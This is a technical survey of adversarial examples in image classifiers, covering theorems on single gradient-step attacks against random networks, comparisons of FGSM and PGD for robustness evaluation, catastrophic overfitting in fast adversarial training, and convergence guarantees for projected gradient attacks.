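Bubeck and colleagues first treat smooth activations, where ψ is not constant and both ψ and its derivative are Lipschitz. Let γ be the acceptable probability of failure, and let η have the opposite sign to f(x) and magnitude C₃√log(1/γ). If k ≥ C₁ log³(1/γ) and d ≥ C₂ log(k/γ) log(1/γ), then the step η∇f(x) flips the prediction with probability at least 1 − γ. The step is at most C₄√log(1/γ) long, and the four constants depend only on ψ. The condition on d allows the width k to grow faster than any power of d, provided it grows slower than exponentially.

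The second theorem gives the same result for the ReLU, with steps of the same order, but under stricter width conditions. It assumes k ≥ C₁d log²(d) and d/log(d) ≥ C₂ log⁴(k) log(1/γ), so the width k must exceed d by a logarithmic factor and stay below roughly exp(d^0.24).

These conditions apply to very large d. If the constants and log(1/γ) were all 1, a ReLU network with 3,072 inputs would need at least 198,000 hidden units to meet the first condition but no more than 83 to meet the second. It would need about 2.4 million inputs before any number of hidden units could meet both.

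In 2021, Bubeck and colleagues ran experiments alongside the proof and found that one step also worked on far smaller networks. They tried 10,000 combinations of a random network and a random input at each size, and a gradient step flipped every prediction once d and k were above 50. They allowed |η| up to 20, which is generous at d = 50 because the input's length is only about 7. The average η needed stayed roughly constant as d and k grew, which is better evidence that a small step is enough. Networks with up to six hidden layers showed the same pattern, though they had to be larger before every prediction flipped.

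### Why the ReLU is harder

The second derivative of the ReLU is zero everywhere except at zero, where it doesn't exist, so we can't use the curvature argument. The gradient changes only when hidden units switch on or off. Unit i switches between x and x + δ if wᵢ · x and wᵢ · (x + δ) have opposite signs. This is rare for short steps, because wᵢ · x is of order 1 while wᵢ · δ is of order ‖δ‖/√d.

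With 3,072 input dimensions, a step of length 2 at right angles to x switches about 1.1% of the units if the direction is chosen independently of the weights. This changes the gradient by about 15% of its length, which is several times the smooth estimate but still small enough for the lemma to guarantee a flip on most inputs.

The real attack direction depends on the weights, so the proof has to bound the gradient's change in all directions at once. The standard method is to check a fine grid of points and show that the gradient can't change much between neighbouring ones. The second step fails for the ReLU, because a unit can switch on or off between two points however close they are. Bubeck and colleagues call this the microscopic scale and bound the number of units that switch. If the grid is fine enough, with high probability at most 4d units switch anywhere near a given grid point.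 Together they contribute at most about √(d/k) to the gradient, up to logarithmic factors. This is negligible only if k is much larger than d, which explains the lower limit on the width. The upper limit also comes from the grid, since a wider network needs a finer grid with more points to check.

### Widths near d and exponential widths

The ReLU theorem left two cases open, one of which was a width k close or equal to d. Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, had already covered widths much smaller than d, though with many small steps instead of one.

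Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021) closed this gap in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*. They assume only that the input dimension and every layer's width exceed a certain power of the logarithm of the largest of these values. With one hidden layer, this assumption allows k = d, and one step is enough.

The other case was a width that grows exponentially with d. Bubeck and colleagues suspected that this case might be fundamentally different, because an infinitely wide random network is a Gaussian process, a random function whose values at any finite set of inputs have a joint Gaussian distribution. Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, proved that one step works at any width that grows with d, however fast, and also on the Gaussian process.

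The lemma's r covers a whole ball around x, but its proof uses only the gradients on the line that the attack follows. Montanari and Wu therefore avoid the grid by showing that the network is close to linear along that line. This is difficult because the line depends on the same random weights as the function. But the slopes ψ′(wᵢ · x) depend on the weights only through the k numbers wᵢ · x. Once those are fixed, the parts of the weight vectors perpendicular to x are still random, so Montanari and Wu can treat them as fresh draws.

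This method also covers more activation functions. ψ has to be continuous and not constant, and its derivative has to exist and be continuous almost everywhere and grow no faster than some power of its input. The theorem for these activations doesn't give the rate at which the success probability approaches 1, but a second theorem does for activations with a bounded slope.

As the input dimension d grows, the probability that a gradient step of length s flips the prediction of a wide two-layer ReLU network approaches the probability that a standard Gaussian variable lies between −s and s. This follows from the limiting formula in Montanari and Wu's proof. The limit is 68% for a step of length 1, 95% for 2 and 99.7% for 3. With 3,072 input dimensions, a step of length 3 is 5.4% of the length of the input. A linear classifier with random weights gives the same probabilities.

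Taking more gradient steps could not find a much smaller adversarial perturbation on such networks. In *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Random Deep Neural Networks*, De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd (2020) proved that, for infinitely wide random networks, with high probability every input within a distance of order ‖x‖/√d of x, up to logarithmic factors, has the same prediction as x. Even a perfect attack would therefore need a perturbation of nearly the same order as the single gradient step.

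### Deeper and convolutional networks

Daniely and Schacham's result also holds for deeper ReLU networks, provided that the depth is fixed and each layer's width is a vanishing fraction of the previous layer's. They proved that gradient descent with sufficiently small steps flips the prediction within a distance of order ‖x‖/√d, again up to logarithmic factors. They only had to show that the gradient never becomes short near x, because an attack that keeps recomputing the gradient can adjust to changes in its direction, and the score changes at a rate equal to the gradient's length. For a single step to work, the gradient must also keep roughly the same direction.

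Bartlett and colleagues proved this stronger property for ReLU networks of any fixed depth, so one step is enough for these networks too, and the layers no longer have to shrink. The required perturbation is still of order 1/√d relative to the input, but the constant in their bound grows exponentially with depth. Their proof adds up the changes in the gradient layer by layer, and the bound for each layer depends on the narrowest layer before it. Montanari and Wu then extended the one-step result to their wider class of activations, with no condition on the widths except that each grows without limit.

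Some restriction on depth is unavoidable. A wide random ReLU layer brings any two inputs closer in direction. If the angle between them is θ, the cosine of the angle after the layer is about sin(θ)/π + (1 − θ/π)cos(θ). Two inputs at right angles are about 71° apart after one layer and 60° apart after two. Bartlett and colleagues prove that in very wide networks with at least d³ layers, the output is nearly the same for all inputs of a given length, with probability at least 90%. Every input then gets the same prediction, so there are no adversarial examples.

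Montanari and Wu point out that this is a special case, since a classifier that always gives the same answer is robust but useless. If a deep random network gives each answer on a substantial share of inputs, then most inputs lie close to the decision boundary, by a geometric argument. Nobody knows whether one step can find the adversarial examples in such a network, but Montanari and Wu expect it to be harder because the function becomes rougher as depth increases.

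Convolutional networks use the same weights at every position in an image, which leaves less independent randomness to use in a proof. Daniely (2025), in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities*, proved that adversarial examples exist in random convolutional ReLU networks of any fixed depth and any width, subject to a mild lower limit on the number of channels. The proof uses the symmetry of the random weights and doesn't show how to find the examples.

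In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Mehalel (2026) prove that a single gradient step succeeds with probability at least 95%, and that for typical inputs the distance is of order ‖x‖/√d, where d is now the number of entries in the input. They assume that the number of channels doesn't grow too much from one layer to the next and that the activation is twice differentiable. The ReLU isn't twice differentiable, and they only conjecture the same result for it.

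### What training changes

All these proofs rely on independent random weights. Training makes the weights depend on the data and on one another, so terms that cancelled in the random network may no longer cancel. Training can also raise the score on an image without lengthening the gradient in proportion, or increase the curvature. Either change can push r past the point where the lemma guarantees a flip. In practice, adversarial training can produce networks that resist a single step but fail against repeated ones.

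The one-step result still holds after training that barely moves the weights. *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training* (Wang, Mianjy and colleagues, 2022) studies two-layer ReLU networks in which no hidden unit's weight vector moves further than a constant divided by √k from its random starting point. This setting, called lazy training, is standard in proofs that gradient descent learns successfully. With high probability, one gradient step of relative size about 1/√d flips the prediction for every choice of weights in that range, so adversarial training doesn't help unless it moves the weights further.

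The theorem assumes a width of at least d^2.4, which is more than 230 million hidden units for a CIFAR-10 image. Wang and colleagues (2022) found in experiments that robust accuracy rose as they let the weights move further from their starting values. Dohmatob and Bietti (2022), in *On the (Non-)Robustness of Two-Layer Neural Networks in Different Learning Regimes*, found that lazy training can worsen robustness because the random initial weights are badly scaled. Both results suggest that some of the vulnerability in the lazy setting comes from initialisation, and that moving the weights further during training could remove it.

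A trained network's weights can also stay random in directions orthogonal to the training data. If every training input lies in a low-dimensional subspace, gradient descent changes the first layer's weight vectors only within that subspace, so their components orthogonal to it keep their random initial values. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (2023) proves that an attacker can flip the prediction by moving the input out of the subspace, along a combination of these random components.

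Experiments on ordinary trained networks have found adversarial examples at similar distances. In 2020, De Palma and colleagues found that training on MNIST hardly changed the distance to the nearest adversarial example, while training on CIFAR-10 cut it to roughly a third. The same year, Daniely and Schacham trained small networks to tell odd digits from even ones, and gradient descent usually found adversarial examples within a few units of images with norm 28. These distances don't show whether one gradient step is enough, and Daniely and Schacham used repeated steps.

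Bartlett and colleagues left open whether trained networks stay nearly linear, and the 2026 theorem for convolutional networks still assumes random weights. Once r reaches 100%, the lemma gives no guarantee for any step size. In 2019, Sotoudeh and Thakur measured how much the gradient changes on the way to an FGSM image, and the average was well above 100%. A single step may still succeed on such a network, so the evaluator has to test the attack on the model itself.

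## Testing the starting gradient on a trained model

An evaluator can test whether one gradient is enough on a trained network by comparing the success rates and perturbations of FGSM and PGD, or by comparing the starting gradient with gradients at random points within the budget. All of these tests can give misleading results, especially on a network trained with one-step attacks.

### The gap between FGSM and PGD

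The simplest test is to run FGSM and PGD on the same images. If PGD causes many more misclassifications, the later gradients led to errors that the starting gradient did not. Gomes (2022), in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, ran this comparison on 25 CIFAR-10 networks, seven of which appear in the table. The accuracies are percentages under an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, and the last column gives the cosine between the FGSM and PGD perturbations.

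| Network | FGSM | PGD | AutoAttack | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, 20 epochs | 3.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.29 |
| Ordinary training, 100 epochs | 43.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.06 |
| PGD training | 35.0 | 29.5 | 27.5 | 0.72 |
| FGSM training, successful run | 33.5 | 27.5 | 26.0 | 0.70 |
| FGSM training, collapsed run | 73.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.07 |
| Feature Scatter (published defence) | 71.5 | 67.5 | 39.0 | 0.48 |
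| Adversarial Interpolation (published defence) | 76.0 | 73.5 | 39.0 | 0.45 |

All the accuracies are multiples of half a percentage point, so the sample was probably only 200 images, and differences of a few points may be chance. The 73-point gap on the collapsed network is too large to be chance. But a large gap shows only that the FGSM result is unreliable, not that the network has a defence. The ordinary network trained for 100 epochs has no defence, and its gap is 43 points.

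A small gap between FGSM and PGD can be falsely reassuring, because both attacks may fail for the same reason. On Feature Scatter, PGD lowered accuracy by only four points more than FGSM did, and AutoAttack lowered it by another 28.5 points.

The PGD attack also has to be strong enough to reveal the gap. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026), a network was losing its robustness to ten-step PGD while its accuracy under three-step PGD, with steps of 2/255, rose to 86%. Starting from the unmodified image, three such steps can move a pixel by at most 6/255, which is less than the budget of 8/255. Ten steps weren't always enough either. One of Pan's training runs kept a high PGD accuracy on the validation images although its robustness on the test images had collapsed.

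### The cosine between the two perturbations

Success rates don't measure how similar the FGSM and PGD perturbations are. If both attacks move every pixel by the full ε, the cosine between their perturbations is 1 − 2q, where q is the share of pixels they move in opposite directions. On that assumption, q is 14% for the PGD-trained network in the table and nearly half for the collapsed network, about the same as for two random patterns.

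On Feature Scatter and Adversarial Interpolation, this test does better than the accuracy gap. These two defences have cosines of 0.48 and 0.45, whereas Gomes measured cosines between 0.65 and 0.77 on the other nine published defences.

FGSM can still succeed when the cosine is low. The ordinary network trained for 20 epochs has a cosine of 0.29, yet FGSM fools it on nearly every image. One reason is that the cosine gives equal weight to every pixel the attacks move by the same amount, including pixels whose derivatives are almost zero. Another is that an undefended network has many adversarial examples around each image, so two attacks can succeed in quite different directions. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) found more than 50 mutually perpendicular adversarial directions for 30% of the images they tested on an ordinary ImageNet network.

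The cosine also can't distinguish a collapsed network from an undefended one, since both can score below 0.1. A low cosine together with high accuracy under FGSM suggests that the network has collapsed.

### Gradients at random points

A PGD run isn't needed for the remaining test. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, define gradient alignment as the average of

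cos(∇J(x), ∇J(x + η)),

where each entry of η is uniformly random between −ε and ε. The alignment is 1 if the gradient is constant throughout the budget. An alignment near 0 means that the starting gradient has almost no bearing on the gradient a short distance away. Each random point costs one extra gradient computation.

If the cosine between two gradients is c ≥ 0, their difference is at least √(1 − c²) times as long as the first gradient. This minimum is 31% of the first gradient's length when c is 0.95. When c is 0.05 it is 99.9%, so the linearisation lemma guarantees practically nothing.

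High alignment doesn't imply that the loss is close to linear, because the cosine doesn't depend on the gradient's length. If the gradient kept its direction but shrank to a hundredth of its size, the loss would rise far less than FGSM predicts. Random points are also a poor sample of the points the attack reaches. With 3,072 inputs, a random η is almost perpendicular to the FGSM perturbation and only about 58% as long. The loss could therefore curve sharply along the FGSM direction even if alignment is high at random points.

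### Catastrophic overfitting

Adversarial training runs an attack on every batch of training images, so replacing PGD with FGSM avoids most of the added computation. The replacement also creates a problem, because the weights determine both the loss on the attacked image and the gradient that the attack uses. Tramèr and colleagues pointed out that training can lower the loss either by making the network robust or by changing its starting gradient to point in a direction that does little to fool the network.

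They found the second outcome in Inception v3, an ImageNet network that Kurakin and colleagues had trained on one-step attacks. The cosine between one-step and multi-step perturbations was 0.13 for the ordinary version and 0.02 for the adversarially trained one. The gradient's average length was 0.17 in the adversarially trained version, compared with 0.10 in the ordinary one, so the gradient hadn't vanished.

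In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) named the sudden form of this failure catastrophic overfitting. They trained CIFAR-10 networks with FGSM at ε = 8/255 and tested them with 50-step PGD and ten random restarts. Standard FGSM training gave 85.18% accuracy on unmodified images and 0.00% under PGD. Starting each training attack from a random point within the budget raised accuracy under PGD to 44.01%, and also using a step of 10/255 raised it to 46.06%. With a step of 16/255, it fell back to 0.00%. Training with seven-step PGD gave 50.69%.

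In 2020, Andriushchenko and Flammarion tracked the collapse in a ResNet-18, a standard image network, where it occurred around epoch 23. The network's accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0% while its accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%, so an evaluator who ran only FGSM would have concluded that robustness had doubled. Within one epoch, gradient alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05, and the cosine between the FGSM and PGD perturbations also fell.

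An FGSM attack can improve accuracy. One of Gomes's networks, trained with FGSM at ε = 16/255, correctly classified 71.0% of unmodified images and 88.5% of images attacked with FGSM at the same ε. It classified none of the images correctly when they were attacked with PGD.

#### How the gradient becomes useless

Large networks are hard to inspect, so Andriushchenko and Flammarion reproduced the collapse in a network with a single convolutional layer and four filters. One filter had become an edge detector that strongly amplifies pixel noise. Its output on an unmodified image was mostly negative, so the ReLUs after it were mostly off. A little random noise switched nearly half of them on, and the gradient changed completely. Setting this one filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. They couldn't find individual filters responsible for the collapse in deep networks.

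FGSM training does work at first. The ResNet-18 had an alignment of 0.85 before any training, as the theorems about random networks would suggest.

In 2026, Pan saved the weights every 100 batches to examine the collapse in finer detail. Between two consecutive checkpoints, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, and the cosine between the training attack and PGD fell from 0.82 to 0.00. Accuracy on unmodified images rose from 73% to 80%. In measurements every 50 batches, the cosine fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches before accuracy under PGD dropped, so it gave an earlier warning than the gap between the attacks.

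A running average of the weights stayed robust throughout. Pan interpolated linearly from these averaged weights to the collapsed ones and found that the training loss changed by at most 7.5% while robustness fell by about 70%, so the training loss barely penalized the collapse.

Other recent work describes the change in terms of what the network has learned. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that a collapsed network has almost completely lost the features that several classes share. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, in which a network responds to a particular trigger pattern. These accounts could all be true of the same network, and none changes the test an evaluator should run.

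#### Why random starts help training

Wong and colleagues thought that random starts helped because they produced more varied perturbations. Plain FGSM changes nearly every pixel by exactly ε, so a network could become robust to changes of that size but not to smaller ones. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by training with PGD but forcing every pixel's change to exactly +ε or −ε. Robust accuracy was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for normal PGD training, so a lack of variety wasn't the problem.

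Their own explanation is that a random start makes the perturbation shorter. After a random start, a step of size α and clipping, the root-mean-square length is

√d · √(ε²/3 + α²/2 − α³/(6ε)).

With ε = 8/255 and α = 10/255, the formula gives a random-start perturbation about as long as a plain FGSM perturbation of size 7/255, and the linear approximation is more accurate over shorter distances. When α = 2ε, the formula gives the full FGSM length √d · ε, because the step moves every pixel's perturbation to ±ε wherever it started. Wong and colleagues again found 0.00% robust accuracy at this step size. Andriushchenko and Flammarion then trained with plain FGSM at 7/255, without random starts. Using the best checkpoint from each run, they got 45.35% robust accuracy, compared with 45.60% with random starts and 36.35% with plain FGSM at 8/255.

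*Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) offers a different explanation: random starts help the network recover after a collapse. In its experiments, FGSM training without random starts also produced a robust network if a few batches of PGD training followed each collapse. The two explanations are compatible, because shorter perturbations could make collapses rarer while random starts help the network recover from those that still occur.

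Either way, the protection from random starts is temporary. In *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), they delayed the collapse from epoch 20 to epoch 70. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) found that random starts raised the largest workable budget only from 6/255 to 9/255, and that accuracy under PGD was zero at 10/255.

#### Training for aligned gradients

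Andriushchenko and Flammarion proposed a more direct remedy, GradAlign, which adds a penalty of 1 minus the gradient alignment to the training loss. It prevented the collapse at every budget they tried, up to 32/255, but made training about three times slower than with plain FGSM. *SORA* (2026), in its survey of earlier work, lists later remedies that include larger random noise and step sizes that adapt during training.

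Pan (2026) used AutoAttack to test CIFAR-10 networks at ε = 8/255, choosing the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy under PGD. Robust accuracy was 47.99% for networks trained with GradAlign, 43.09% for FGSM with random starts and 37.28% for plain FGSM. The results for FGSM with random starts had a standard deviation of more than five points across runs. Pan's own method, which resets the weights to their running average when validation accuracy under PGD drops by more than eight points, reached 50.45%. None of its four runs collapsed, though Pan calculates that four runs can't rule out a collapse rate as high as 53%.

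So a network trained on one-step attacks isn't necessarily broken. But gradient alignment is a weaker test of a GradAlign network than of others, because GradAlign optimises alignment during training. The comparison with PGD is a more independent test.

### A random move before the single step

Tramèr and colleagues also used randomness in the attack itself. They suspected that the loss was sharply curved very close to each image, so that a gradient taken slightly further away would be a better guide. Their attack first moves every pixel up or down by α at random, to a point x′, and then takes one gradient step with the rest of the budget:

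x″ = x′ + (ε − α) · sign(∇J(x′)).

On a linear model, the random move gains nothing on average, so with α = ε/2 the attack achieves only half of FGSM's gain. If the attack does better than FGSM on a real network, the starting gradient must be misleading.

In 2017 they tested a version that pushes each image towards its least likely class, on 10,000 ImageNet images at ε = 16/256. Adding the random move raised the error rate of the adversarially trained Inception v3 from 26.6% to 64.8%, and those of the three ordinary networks they tested by 6 to 10 percentage points.

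A two-step attack on the same Inception network reached only 58.3%. It differed from the randomised attack in using the first half of the budget to follow the starting gradient instead of moving each pixel up or down at random. The random first step therefore worked better on this network. On the ordinary networks, the two-step attack was stronger by 6 to 14 points.

A one-step attack is still unreliable with the random move, since training can defeat this version too. Tramèr and colleagues trained an MNIST network on the randomised attack until it classified more than 90% of such examples correctly, but its accuracy under 20-step PGD was 18.0%.

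### Stable gradients without robustness

A high gradient cosine means that the gradient is stable, which makes the attack's direction reliable. Whether the attack succeeds also depends on how steep the loss is and how far the image is from the decision boundary, which the cosine doesn't measure. So although collapsed networks have very low cosines, a high cosine is not a sign of robustness. On the linear classifier with 3,072 inputs, for example, every cosine is 1, and a sign step still flips its label.

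In *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (August 2026), Durgule looked for the same dissociation in trained networks. Durgule trained three versions of a small network with two convolutional layers on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 28 × 28 greyscale images of clothing. One version had ordinary training, and the other two had adversarial training with 20-step PGD at ε = 0.1 and ε = 0.2. Durgule measured robust accuracy on all 10,000 test images using 20-step PGD with three random restarts, and also recorded every step of a single PGD run from a random starting point for each of 3,000 correctly classified images per model.

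The cosine between the first two gradients averaged 0.758 for the model trained at ε = 0.1 and 0.198 for the model trained at ε = 0.2. At a budget of 0.2, their robust accuracies were 8.35% and 68.24%, so the model whose gradient direction changed far less was much less robust.

That contrast is weaker than it looks, because the cosines come from attacks with a budget of 0.1, where the two models had almost the same robust accuracy (73.0% and 75.3%). The comparison still shows that two models can be about equally robust and have very different gradient cosines, so the cosine doesn't determine robustness, at least for one small architecture on one easy dataset. Durgule suggests that training with the larger budget flattened the loss around each image. Where the loss is nearly flat, the gradient can change direction a lot without the loss changing much.

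These cosines also differ from gradient alignment as Andriushchenko and Flammarion define it, which uses the gradient at the unmodified image. The runs started from random points, so neither gradient came from that image.

### Effective directions far from the gradient

A more basic objection is that the gradient may not be the best attack direction. *Random Directional Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* (Luo, Wu and colleagues, 2019) starts from the gradient and searches for a better direction by hill climbing. At each iteration, the attack picks ten entries of the direction vector v, rotates them in pairs, and keeps the first rotation that lowers the true class's probability at x + ε · sign(v). It stops when the network misclassifies the input or no rotation lowers that probability.

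On MNIST at ε = 0.1, FGSM succeeded on 44.63% of images and this search succeeded on 96.21%. On images where FGSM failed and the search succeeded, the average angle between the successful direction and the gradient ranged from 18° to 85°, depending on the dataset and the budget.

The success rates are good evidence that FGSM misses many adversarial examples within its own budget. The angles are harder to interpret because they describe v before the attack takes the sign of each component. The vectors (1, 0.01) and (0.01, 1) are about 89° apart but produce the same sign step. The average angles also cover only images on which the gradient had failed. On the other images, the successful direction was usually very close to the gradient.

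Luo and colleagues call their method a one-step attack, but finding the direction of that step can take many iterations, each of which tests up to about 360 rotations. Any perturbation can be reached in one step once its direction is known. Iterative gradient attacks had similar success rates in many of their tests, so their objection to gradient directions applies mainly to relying on the starting gradient alone. They tested only networks with ordinary training, and Gomes also found low cosines between FGSM and PGD on such networks.

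### When one step is informative

A successful FGSM attack is evidence that the model is vulnerable, whatever the cosines are. A failed one is evidence of robustness only when a PGD attack that can use the whole budget does little better and both cosines are high. There is no universal threshold for "high". Gomes recommends comparing the FGSM–PGD cosine with that of a network known to be robust and with the same architecture, because the values differ between architectures.

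The evaluator should disregard a failed FGSM attack if adding a random first step makes the attack stronger or if accuracy rises under attack. The evaluator should also disregard a failed FGSM attack on any network trained on one-step attacks until a strong PGD attack confirms the result.

Even on networks that pass these tests, FGSM gives only a rough upper bound on robust accuracy. On the nine published defences with cosines between 0.65 and 0.77, robust accuracy was 6 to 12.5 points higher under FGSM than under AutoAttack. One step can expose a weak model with little computation, but to report robust accuracy, an evaluator has to recompute the gradient repeatedly.

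## What convergence the iterations can guarantee

PGD can correct its direction by recomputing the gradient, but a run can still fail, and the meaning of that failure depends on where the run stops. "Convergence" can mean any of three claims about that end point. The weakest is that the iterates settle, meaning that the steps shrink towards zero. A stronger claim is that they reach a stationary point, where no small allowed move raises the loss to first order. The strongest is that they find the worst case, the highest loss within the budget.

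An attack can settle without reaching a stationary point, or reach one without finding the worst case, which is the allowed perturbation with the highest loss. If the attack starts with step size α and halves it at every iteration, it can't move any pixel by more than 2α in total, so it settles whatever the gradients are. A stationary point can be a low local maximum, a saddle point or even a local minimum, because the gradient is zero there too. A failed attack proves robustness only if it has found the worst case, and only with a loss such as the margin loss, whose sign shows whether the model has made an error. Finding the worst case is usually intractable, so a theorem about gradient steps that take little compute is unlikely to guarantee it without strong assumptions about the network.

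Convergence matters only for the images on which an attack keeps failing. A successful attack can take very few iterations. In *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) needed a median of only three to fool an undefended ImageNet network, with ε = 4/255 and steps of ε/4.

### Gradient steps of size 1/L

The standard theorem covers a loss J that is L-smooth but not necessarily concave, so it may have many local maxima. Write gₜ for the gradient at the current point xₜ. The attack steps along the gradient itself, not its sign, and then projects:

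xₜ₊₁ = P(xₜ + gₜ/L).

Smoothness limits how far J can fall below its linear approximation:

J(xₜ₊₁) ≥ J(xₜ) + gₜ · (xₜ₊₁ − xₜ) − (L/2)‖xₜ₊₁ − xₜ‖₂².

Because the allowed set is convex, the direction from the projected point back to the unprojected point makes an angle of at least 90° with the direction to any other allowed point. Taking xₜ as that other point gives gₜ · (xₜ₊₁ − xₜ) ≥ L‖xₜ₊₁ − xₜ‖₂². Each step therefore raises the loss by at least (L/2)‖xₜ₊₁ − xₜ‖₂².

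Now define the projected gradient as Gₜ = L(xₜ₊₁ − xₜ). It equals gₜ when the projection changes nothing, and it is zero exactly at a stationary point. In these terms each step gains at least ‖Gₜ‖₂²/(2L). All T steps together can't gain more than R, the difference between the highest loss within the budget and the loss at the start. So the smallest squared projected gradient along the way satisfies

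min ‖Gₜ‖₂² ≤ 2LR/T.

The squared length falls as 1/T, so the length falls as 1/√T. Making the guarantee ten times as tight therefore takes 100 times as many steps. The steps also shrink to zero, because their squared lengths have a finite sum. The first two claims follow from the theorem, but the third does not. If J were concave, every stationary point would be a worst case, but the loss of a neural network generally isn't concave in its input.

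Evaluators seldom use the raw gradient update under an ℓ∞ budget. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *A Frank-Wolfe Framework for Efficient and Effective Adversarial Attacks*, explain that gradients near a natural image are small, so raw gradient steps need a large step size to make progress. But a large step size quickly takes the input outside the budget, and after projection the input hardly moves. *Rethinking PGD Attack* (2023) found that in later iterations, sign steps changed the perturbation more than raw gradient steps did and brought more pixels close to the edge of the budget. Its modified raw-gradient attack outperformed ordinary PGD in the paper's tests, so an attack can work well without the sign, but most evaluators still run PGD with it.

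### Why sign steps can stall

A sign step that stays within the allowed set moves each of the d pixel values by α, so its squared length is α²d. The smoothness inequality then gives

J(xₜ₊₁) − J(xₜ) ≥ α‖gₜ‖₁ − Lα²d/2.

The first term shrinks with the gradient, but the second stays the same. Once the average absolute derivative has fallen to Lα/2, the right-hand side is zero and the next step may lower the loss. Adding up T steps gives

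min ‖gₜ‖₁ ≤ R/(αT) + Lαd/2,

and more iterations reduce only the first term.

The stall can occur even with a single pixel. Suppose the loss is −(L/2)(x − c)², which peaks at x = c, and the step size α is 2/255. If x starts 1/255 below c, the first step moves it to 1/255 above c and the second moves it back, so the loss never changes. The derivative at both points has magnitude Lα/2, exactly the threshold. If x starts only 0.5/255 below c, the first step moves it to 1.5/255 above c and the loss falls.

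A smaller α lowers the threshold but slows early progress. The best fixed choice for a run of T steps is α = √(2R/(LdT)), which gives min ‖gₜ‖₁ ≤ √(2LdR/T), again a rate of 1/√T. The step size can instead be proportional to the gradient's size. With the ℓ∞ smoothness constant L∞ that Balles and colleagues recommend for sign methods, the best step size is ‖gₜ‖₁/L∞, which guarantees a gain of at least ‖gₜ‖₁²/(2L∞). Both choices need a constant that the evaluator usually doesn't know.

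These bounds hold only while the projection is inactive. Doldo and colleagues found exact cycles in PGD on the boundary of the budget but none in the interior. In their two-dimensional example, one pixel stays at its limit while the other jumps back and forth across its best value. On one CIFAR-10 model, the cosine between successive sign gradients settled near 0.7, which means that about 15% of the signs changed at each step. If a fixed-step attack without momentum or randomness returns to an earlier point, it will repeat the same steps forever. The evaluator can then stop it without changing the result, but its failure does not prove that the image is robust.

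Tao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *The Power of Decaying Steps*, describe the stall in terms of step size. A sign step moves pixel i by α/|gᵢ| times its derivative gᵢ, so it is a gradient step whose step size for that pixel grows without limit as the derivative approaches zero, whereas convergence theorems usually require step sizes that shrink. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) likewise notes that these step sizes can prevent convergence even on a convex problem.

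Tao and colleagues replace the sign with a running average of gradients and per-pixel step sizes that never increase. They prove that the loss at the average of the iterates comes within a constant multiple of 1/√T of the maximum. The proof assumes that the loss is concave throughout the budget, so it supports the third claim only under that condition. They justify the assumption by noting that a successful adversarial example has a higher loss than the original image and lies close to it. Neither fact implies concavity, since a convex loss can also rise over a short distance. The attack also returns its last iterate, not the average that the theorem describes.

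One of their experimental results concerns transfer between networks rather than convergence. When they computed images on one network and tested them on another, the success rate of a sign attack fell from 37.1% after two iterations to 15.5% after 20. An attack can keep improving on the first network while its images become less effective on the second.

### Deng and colleagues' theorem for wide networks

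*Towards Understanding the Dynamics of the First-Order Adversaries* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2020) proves that PGD comes close to a local maximum on a network with one hidden layer of m units and the softplus activation log(1 + eᶻ), a smooth version of the ReLU. The weights are random, with variance 1/d in the hidden layer and values of ±1/√m in the output layer. The attack starts at a random point inside an ℓ2 ball and takes raw gradient steps of size η to increase the squared error (y − f)².

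The theorem also assumes that:

- the width m is at least of order d^(5/2);
- the budget ε is below a limit of order 1/(log m)²;
- the step size η is below a limit of the same order and also below ε²;
- the error |y − f| stays between two positive constants throughout the budget.

With high probability, PGD with step size η then takes O(η⁻²) iterations to reach a point on the boundary of the budget within O(η^½) of a local maximum. Halving the guaranteed distance requires a quarter of the step size and 16 times as many iterations.

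The proof first shows that the gradient doesn't vanish inside the budget, so every step there makes progress and the attack soon reaches the boundary. There, the projection cancels the part of the gradient that points straight outwards, and only the part along the surface moves the input. Each step raises the loss by an amount of order η² until that part is shorter than about √η. Because the loss has a limited range, this takes O(η⁻²) iterations. Deng and colleagues also show that the stationary points on the boundary aren't saddle points, and that an attack with a random start is very unlikely to get stuck near a point where the loss is lowest.

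With a fixed step size η, the theorem guarantees only that PGD gets near the maximum. A corollary shows that if the steps shrink after PGD has reached this neighbourhood, the distance to the maximum falls to zero, provided that the steps tend to zero and their sum is infinite. The infinite sum rules out halving the step at every iteration, which can leave PGD short of the maximum. If the step size is c/s, where s counts the iterations, the squared distance also falls as 1/s for a suitable constant c.

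Deng and colleagues prove that, for a small enough budget, the loss has only one local maximum on the boundary, so PGD approaches the worst case. This third claim applies where iteration is least useful, because a very small budget makes the gradient's direction nearly constant, and a single step along the starting gradient already ends close to the best point.

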